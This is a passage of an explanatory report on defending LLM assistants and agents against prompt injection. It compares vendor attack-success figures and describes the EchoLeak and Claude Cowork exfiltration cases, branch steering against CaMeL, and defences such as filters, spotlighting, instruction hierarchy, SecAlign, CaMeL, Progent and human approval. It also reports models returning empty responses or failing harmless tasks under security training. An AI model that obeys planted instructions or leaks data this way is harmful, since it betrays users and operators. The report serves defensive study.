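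Replacing the model reduced attack success far more. With extended thinking on, a single attack attempt in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview, a fortyfold reduction. The adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++*, whose attacker was unconnected to Anthropic, supported the same conclusion.

The setting matters about as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed most of the time when it operated a screen. An operator who read only the coding result would have badly overestimated the model's safety in a browser.

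The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and describes the model as almost immune in Anthropic's own software. The result is excellent, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attacks on Mythos Preview without safeguards had already succeeded in only one of 148 scenarios, so the Opus 5 result is hardly evidence of further progress.

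Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from November 17. A newer model isn't always harder to attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that resistance to jailbreaks got worse in the GPT-6.2 models, after which OpenAI adjusted what these models refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

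### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between models from one company on one test. OpenAI's August update reported an attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra card reports 96.23% robustness for the same model, which is the same result expressed as the share of attacks that failed. Astra's attack success rate of 0.21% therefore seems to be directly comparable with Sol's 3.77%.

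GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, improved much less. If the October test was the same, a single attack is about 14 times as likely to succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. If attempts are independent, 100 of them would give an attacker a 19% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against GPT-6 Sol. These are rough estimates, but they show that the furniture company's risk can depend heavily on which model in a range it rents. A larger or more expensive model isn't necessarily more resistant. In August the fastest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, resisted indirect attacks slightly better than the flagship, Sol.

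OpenAI's internal figures share a weakness because GPT-Red helped train the models it now tests. For jailbreaks, OpenAI generated half of its fixed test prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for prompt injection, so Astra may partly have learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attack patterns.

The Gray Swan test is a useful check on this, and Astra does less well on it. The 1,810 attacks came from contests held in early 2026, up to April, and their goals included stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorised payments. An attacker had an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, about 40 times the 0.21% rate in OpenAI's internal test. Most of that gap comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one, but 15 independent attempts at 0.21% would produce a success only 3% of the time. The attacks predate Astra by several months, so attacks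 developed against Astra itself would probably succeed more often.

Gray Swan's results are also the closest thing to a comparison between companies. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra. This favours Anthropic if both companies used the same attacks and treated safeguards in the same way, which buyers should confirm before relying on the comparison. Small differences mean little, since The Decoder reports 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, which are the same underlying model. Anthropic's summary of the 5.1 card calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

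The available comparison for Google's models comes from Anthropic, a competitor with an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview compared 14 models on another benchmark, called ART. Mythos Preview did best, with an attack success rate of 4.8% after 100 attempts, and the Gemini models did worst, at up to 75.6%. The Gemini models in that April comparison are also older than Gemini 4.

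Comparing results across the same company's cards from different years can mislead. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic had probably made the attacks harder since the card for Opus 4.6, so the zero for that older model does not show that it was the safest of the three.

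OpenAI has changed its tests too. In December 2025, it tested GPT-5.2 against known attacks. It has since retired two of its older tests, covering connectors (links to outside services) and function calls, because recent models had saturated them. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors in June but only 0.910 on function calls. Astra may well have closed that gap, but readers can't tell from the card because the test was retired.

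In another test in the Astra card, OpenAI gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, which contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. The planted instructions were effectively indirect injections, but OpenAI files the result under communication between agents, so a buyer who looked only under "prompt injection" would miss GPT-5.6 Sol's worst result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 3.77% of GPT-Red's attacks, and the difference is partly because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke bad behaviour.

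### What the companies leave out

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Average per attempt, and up to 15 | Up to 200 |
| Results by setting | Combined | Separate for coding, computer use and browsing |
| Added safeguards | On, in the Gray Swan test | On and off, for some models |
| Attacks from outside the company | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |
| False-positive rate of injection filters | None reported | None reported |
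| Threshold of injection filters | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic's format is the more useful of the two, because an operator can look up the setting closest to its own and see how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. Both omit false-positive rates, which is a serious gap because a buyer can't tell how much harmless text the safeguards block.

The missing thresholds matter less when a filter is built into a rented service, because the vendor has already set the threshold and the operator usually can't change it. But then the operator can't trade missed attacks against false alarms, and has to run its own harmless mail through the service to find out how much of it the vendor blocks.

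Fuller disclosure is possible. In *BrowseSafe++*, Perplexity published the false-positive rate of its browser filter, the number of harmless tasks that failed because of the filter, and the adaptive test in which the filter did poorly. Neither system card discloses as much about a filter, though both come from much larger companies.

Testing with "attacks from outside the company" is also less independent than the phrase may suggest. Gray Swan supplied the attacks and took part in the testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish. TechRepublic cautions that all such percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real company.

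### Companies that sell filters

Security firms, unlike model makers, benefit when a model's built-in defences look weak. SuperAlign, for example, lists failures of Anthropic's safeguards and states in the heading that vendors' guardrails are not enough. NeuralTrust singled out the low function-call score. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence that another company's filter would have done better.

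Reco, also a security company, ran its own attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The two models received almost the same safety score but responded very differently. Opus 4.8 usually declined and explained what it had detected, and it returned an empty response only 1% of the time. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time overall and 52% of the time in the injection category.

If the model explains that an email contains a suspicious instruction, an employee can act on that. An empty response could equally be the result of a crash, so the customer would get no answer and nobody at the company would know why. Reco's test consisted of attacks, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 returns an empty response to ordinary requests, which is the figure a buyer would most want.

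Independent checks of commercial filters are scarce, and most testers have something to sell or promote. Li and Liu tested Lakera Guard while introducing their own classifier. Fomin works for one security company and Unit 42 belongs to another. Unit 42 doesn't name the platforms it tested, so buyers can't use its results to choose between them.

None of this makes the results wrong. Testers with different interests agree that filters do much worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, and they would have little reason to agree if it were false. Liu's comparison of 15 filters is more useful to a buyer than most because it names the filters and gives both their catch rates and their false-alarm rates. But it covers open filters, and a vendor's paid product may differ from its free model of the same name.

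Microsoft has subjected its own filter to more adversarial testing than most vendors have. The email contest used Microsoft's Prompt Shield as its text classifier, and the organisers published the data, including unflattering results.

### Two failures in deployed products

Microsoft's filter also failed in a product. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an employee one email and make Copilot leak internal information that the employee had access to. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to detect this kind of injection, but the researchers' email got past it and past other protections meant to stop data from leaving.

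Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customers affected. Hosting the service let Microsoft apply the fix quickly once it had one. A company that had built the same assistant itself would have had to find and fix the flaw alone.

The 2026 case involves Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Researchers at PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the CV detector described earlier, showed that a harmless-looking file with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's private data to an outsider. According to SuperAlign, the attack worked with several Claude models and without the user's explicit approval. The agent ran in a sandbox, but the data went out through a route the sandbox allowed.

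Public accounts of Cowork explain the leak more clearly than the repair. A better filter might have recognised that file, but restricting what could be sent over the permitted route, and to whom, would also have stopped other files, whatever their wording.

Researchers found both flaws, and neither case includes a confirmed theft by criminals. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Even if that is right, the average covers only incidents serious enough to count as breaches, so it isn't an estimate of the cost of each attack that a filter misses.

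### Whether filters have stopped real attacks

There is little public evidence that deployed filters have prevented actual harm. Vendors can count the texts their filters block, but that count includes false alarms and attacks the model would have ignored anyway.

A count of blocked attacks can greatly overstate how many successful attacks a filter prevents. In *BrowseSafe++*, the filter blocked about 968 of the 1,024 pages that carried the original attacks, most of them from real websites, but reduced successful attacks only from 41 to 14. A vendor could truthfully announce 968 blocked attacks when the filter had prevented 27 successful ones, or about one for every 36 blocks.

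Those 27 are still the best evidence that filters help against attacks people have used in practice. But the attacks ran in a sandbox, on rewritten pages, against an agent that the original attackers may not have been targeting.

A lack of known victims doesn't help much either, because it is as hard to interpret as OWASP's low incident count.

A vendor could produce much better evidence from its own records. It could replay a sample of blocked texts in a sandbox with the filter off and count how many achieved the attacker's goal. It could do the same with a sample of texts the filter passed, to estimate how many successful attacks the filter had missed. The texts would include customers' private emails and documents, so the vendor would need permission to use them, but it could publish the counts without the texts.

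## Defences that do not depend on recognising an attack

Every filter has to tell attacks from ordinary text, but some other defences do not. Marking and training make a model less likely to obey outside text, whatever the text contains. Design-level defences limit what the system can do, so they hold even if the model obeys the attacker completely. OWASP, the six agencies and David C all recommend such limits, but the main drawback is that they prevent the assistant from completing some tasks.

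### Marking outside text as data

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, alters outside text to make it look different from the operator's instructions, and explains the change to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the text is marked throughout. Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

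Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple attack that tried to make the model answer with a particular word. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it from around 50% to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. The researchers advised against delimiting because an attacker who learned the markers could imitate them.

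Spotlighting did much worse in later testing on AgentDojo, reported in *Kairos* (2026), a paper that introduces a rival defence. With one agent model, attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time without a defence and 30.8% with spotlighting.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. Google found that it works mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an injection, and expected it to do badly in some languages. If so, the model isn't learning which text to distrust, and a good result on 1,000 variations of one attack wouldn't necessarily carry over to others. Microsoft offers spotlighting as part of Prompt Shields. It adds little overhead, so it is a reasonable extra defence, but it doesn't justify giving an assistant more power.

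### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. Their version had three ranks (system, user and tool), and they trained GPT-3.5 to follow it, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Guo and colleagues define the later four-rank rule exactly. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that the *i*-th rank's instructions allow, counting from the top. Then

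*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Suppose the furniture company's system message forbids disclosing other customers' details, and an incoming email tells the model to include another customer's address in its reply. No response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the one in the email. But an instruction to recommend a rival's bookcases may not conflict with anything the company wrote. In that case the rule, read literally, lets the model follow the instruction, so the company still has to think of what to forbid.

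The training by Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Scores in science and mathematics barely changed, but the model's win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. A model can score well in such training by refusing whenever a password comes up, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Even so, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the instruction hierarchy brittle, citing several evaluations of commercial models.

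SecAlign trains the model to follow a stricter rule and ignore every instruction in the data. Each training example is an ordinary request with accompanying data that has an unrelated instruction inserted into it, and the model is trained to prefer answering the original request. *SecAlign* (2024) reported that the strongest attack tested succeeded 8% of the time and simpler ones never did, with no loss of usefulness in a small Llama model.

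The method made larger models worse at working as agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, traced part of the damage to the position of the instructions inserted during training. These had always come at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 15.5% of harmless tasks. When they moved about half of the inserted instructions to the beginning, it completed 84.5%, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before any security training.

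The results were also worse on unfamiliar tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested the improved model on more open-ended work, where the attack success rate rose to 9.0%. Under attack, the model completed 53.4% of tasks, compared with about 80% in AgentDojo.

Chen and colleagues assume that the agent's software correctly labels the source of each piece of text. If the furniture company's software pasted customers' emails into the part of the prompt reserved for staff, the model would receive them as trusted text.

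### Letting privileges fall with the text

David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing, doesn't depend on the model's resistance at all. If a model has read texts from several parties, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the sets of actions each party may take, the cautious reading is that the model may take only the actions in

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

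Under this rule, an injection can achieve only what its author could have done anyway. If the assistant reads emails from two customers in the same conversation, it is not allowed to look up either customer's orders, because neither customer is allowed to see the other's. A mailbox assistant therefore has to start a new conversation for each email, or it will soon be unable to do anything.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its origin and secrecy. A conversation's label combines those of all the messages in it. A program can clear the conversation, or work in a temporary copy and then discard it. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of trusted results, setting aside runs that never finish. A program can make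 exceptions only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

A stricter principle comes from Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, they argue, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer this while they rely on current language models. Instead, they describe six patterns for agents that do less:

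| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about that document |
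| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Change what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program before any outside data arrives | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever the model did before the removal |

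A recruiter screening CVs with an LLM could use map-reduce, with a separate copy of the model reading each CV and returning only a score. Hidden text in a CV could still raise that applicant's score, but it couldn't lower anyone else's or make the system send email.

One of the paper's ten case studies is a chatbot for a furniture retailer. An action selector would limit the chatbot to requests similar to those on an approved list, so it would refuse reasonable requests that the developers hadn't foreseen. For an assistant that handles email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the planning patterns to have little downside in most uses, because outside data should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

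However, a crude limit can make an agent much less useful. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence from AgentDojo in which the agent chooses its tools before starting and loses access to the rest. On banking tasks, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Few companies would accept such a large drop when most of the attacks already failed without the defence.

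### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to make these limits practical. It extends the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the flaw in that pattern that CaMeL repairs. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so they can't change the plan. But the reading model has to find the address in them, and anyone who can alter the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

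CaMeL handles such a request in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When a line requires understanding outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
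4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their records, so an address found in untrusted notes is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a security policy. The policy might allow an email to a known address but require the user's approval for an unknown one.

Because the privileged model writes the program before any outside text arrives, that text can't add a new kind of action. This protection, which researchers call control-flow integrity, doesn't need a policy, but protecting the data inside permitted actions does. The policy check is ordinary code, like the output check that held in the test by Deep and colleagues, but somebody has to write and update the policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

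The interpreter's records can also be incomplete. Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter labels only the steps that run, but a skipped step can also reveal a secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the tracked area, where repeated refusals can disclose a secret a little at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first request, which could be a mistake if an employee pastes in a stranger's text.

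CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that one CaMeL agent can put a summary of outside data into its instructions to another. The second agent treats its instructions as trusted, so an injection in the data can change that agent's program. They fix this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter enforce the separation.

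Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with no security policies. Across five models, the attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone, and 0.0% with the repair. The models differed widely without CaMeL, with 36.1% of the attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The test used a fixed set of attacks, but the result is still more informative than a filter's score on such a set, because the researchers can explain why each remaining attack worked and why the repair stops it.

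### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The original evaluation was encouraging. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks, according to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests by other researchers agree about security but found much higher costs. These are the results in *Kairos* for one agent model:

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
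|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 14.4% | 86.3% |
| Spotlighting | 30.8% | 83.8% |
| Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL, with security policies | 0.4% | 40.4% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to its own set-up and found a similar pattern. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Both papers promote a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL well. Garby and colleagues also promote an alternative, but their test on banking tasks identifies one cause of the lower completion rate. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed.

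Even without policies, the planning model has to write a complete program before seeing any data. To do this well, it needs to know the format of each tool's output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to every tool's description. Stronger models also make better plans. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The furniture company's assistant has a few well-understood tools and does much the same thing each time, so its completion rate would probably fall less than a general-purpose agent's.

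An agent that operates a computer through its screen loses more performance, because its planner can't foresee what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with branches for many possible screens. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim to retain up to 57% of performance is based on the five-attempt result.

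Foerster and colleagues also identified an attack that still works, which they call branch steering. Misleading content on the screen can make the reading model report something false, so that the program takes a branch that suits the attacker, such as one that opens a malicious website. Control-flow integrity holds because every action was in the approved program, but the user is still harmed. The researchers tried cross-checking the reading model's answers, but their attacks got past those checks too.

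These defences can also be slow and use many more tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and changes to the prompt, partly because the model has to write long programs. In the tests by Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. FIDES, a Microsoft design that also tracks where data came from, used about 30 times as many because it consults the planner again after every step. This allows more flexibility, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports only a modest drop in completed tasks in AgentDojo.

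Progent is a compromise that interferes less with an agent's work than CaMeL does. It restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and can update the restrictions as the agent works. The adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* succeeded 52.4% of the time against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o-mini, and 7.7% with Progent. Across the models tested, Progent reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. It is a better choice than CaMeL for an assistant whose mistakes the company can reverse, but CaMeL makes more sense where a single successful attack would be intolerable.

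### A malicious email in a CaMeL-style assistant

The furniture company could apply CaMeL's ideas without asking a model to write a new program for each email. A developer could write one program for the whole mailbox, in which `reader` is the quarantined model:

```
email   = next_email()
number  = reader("Find the order number", email)
order   = look_up_order(number)
reply   = reader("Answer the customer's question", email, order)
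send_email(to=email.sender, text=reply)
summary = reader("Summarise this email", email)
show_to_staff(summary)
```

Suppose an attacker who has bought a chair sends an email about its delivery, with hidden instructions that the quarantined model obeys completely. The results depend on what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's aim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A refund | Blocked | The program contains no step that issues refunds |
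| A message to a third party | Blocked | The program takes the recipient from the sender field, which the quarantined model can't change |
| Another customer's order | Blocked by a policy | The quarantined model may return someone else's order number, but a policy can limit each lookup to the sender's own orders |
| Staff notes in the attacker's own order record | Blocked by a policy | The quarantined model can copy the notes into its reply, but a policy can stop the email if the notes carry a staff-only label |
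| A reply promising a discount | Succeeds | The quarantined model writes the reply, and no policy covers what it promises |
| A misleading summary | Succeeds | The quarantined model writes the summary, and showing it to staff is a permitted step |

Without policies, only the first two attempts would fail. Protection against leaks therefore depends on whether the developer thought to restrict lookups and label the staff notes.

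The misleading summary could do the most damage. An employee who reads in it that a supplier has new bank details may make a payment that the assistant had no power to make. Two measures could guard against this without anyone having to spot the injection. The interpreter tracks the summary's source, so the software could show beside the summary that it came from an outsider's email. The company could also require staff to confirm new bank details by telephone.

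The program would become riskier if it automatically offered a refund whenever the quarantined model reported that an item had arrived damaged. An attacker could then trigger the refund by lying, as a dishonest customer could with a human employee. A cap on refunds would limit the loss in both cases.

### Asking a person to approve risky actions

Human approval can cover actions for which nobody can write a precise rule. Companies usually reserve it for riskier actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to request confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who may change the details of an action before it runs.

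The same document reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. People who see many confirmation requests start approving them without looking. If the furniture company's staff had to approve 2,000 replies a day and spent ten seconds on each, the work would take more than five and a half hours. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read an email and check the answer.

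The best evidence of harm comes from incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. Incident reports leave out the times when a reviewer stopped a bad action, so they can't show how often approval works.

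Attentive reviewers may still disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged how risky 125 agent actions were. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had sorted the actions into two equally common groups, this would mean that two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. A company therefore can't tell staff to approve "safe" actions and expect consistent decisions. The paper also models fatigue but didn't measure it in people.

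Companies can reduce approval requests, though most methods involve a trade-off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. That works only if the sandbox has the right limits. In the Cowork case, the data left by a permitted route. Choosing "always allow" also saves users time but permanently gives the agent more freedom.

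Alternatively, the user can approve a whole plan at once. This suits CaMeL, because the user can inspect the program before any outside text has influenced it. But the user can't yet see the values the program will find, so a new recipient or bank account still needs a separate check.

More interruptions can be better for the user. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation during a long task with confirmation only at the end. Confirming along the way reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment concerned efficiency, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed an attack.

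A company can test whether its reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers some deliberately wrong proposals, with software blocking the action if they approve one. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If staff approve nearly every draft email within two seconds, the assistant is in practice sending email without review.

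Even a careful reviewer would miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an outgoing message can carry information in a form the reader can't see. Approval is therefore better suited to checking a few visible facts, such as the size of a refund or a new recipient, than to checking every word of a reply.

### What is left for the filter

Design-level limits affect how strict a company's filter should be. In the earlier example with the larger PromptShield, the best false-positive rate was 1% when a missed attack cost £5,000, but 0.1% when it cost £100. If limits on the furniture company's assistant reduced the cost of a missed attack that much, the company could use the less strict setting and have two false alarms a day instead of 20.

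With strong enough limits, the filter may not be worth using. At its strictest setting in that illustration, PromptShield would catch 47.5 of the 100 attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, each costing £1. The filter would therefore save money only if a missed attack cost more than about £10.50 on average, and no looser setting would break even at a lower cost.

Some tasks are hard to limit in advance. *AutoDojo* grouped its tasks by how much the user had left to outside content. With the filter PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded on 17.3% of tasks when the user had specified everything, but on 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case an injection can look like ordinary data, so the filter has little to detect. Progent and two similar defences kept attack success at or below 11% in every group, partly because they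 often allowed the agent only to read, which also prevents it from completing tasks that require other actions, such as those on a to-do list.

With limits on the mailbox assistant, the attacks left for the filter would mainly be false promises, misleading summaries and lies that affect which branch a program takes. Filters are poorly suited to catching these because the text may contain no instruction. The filter could still catch cruder attempts and alert staff when someone is probing the assistant. To stop a false invoice, the company would do better to check the bank details against its own records.
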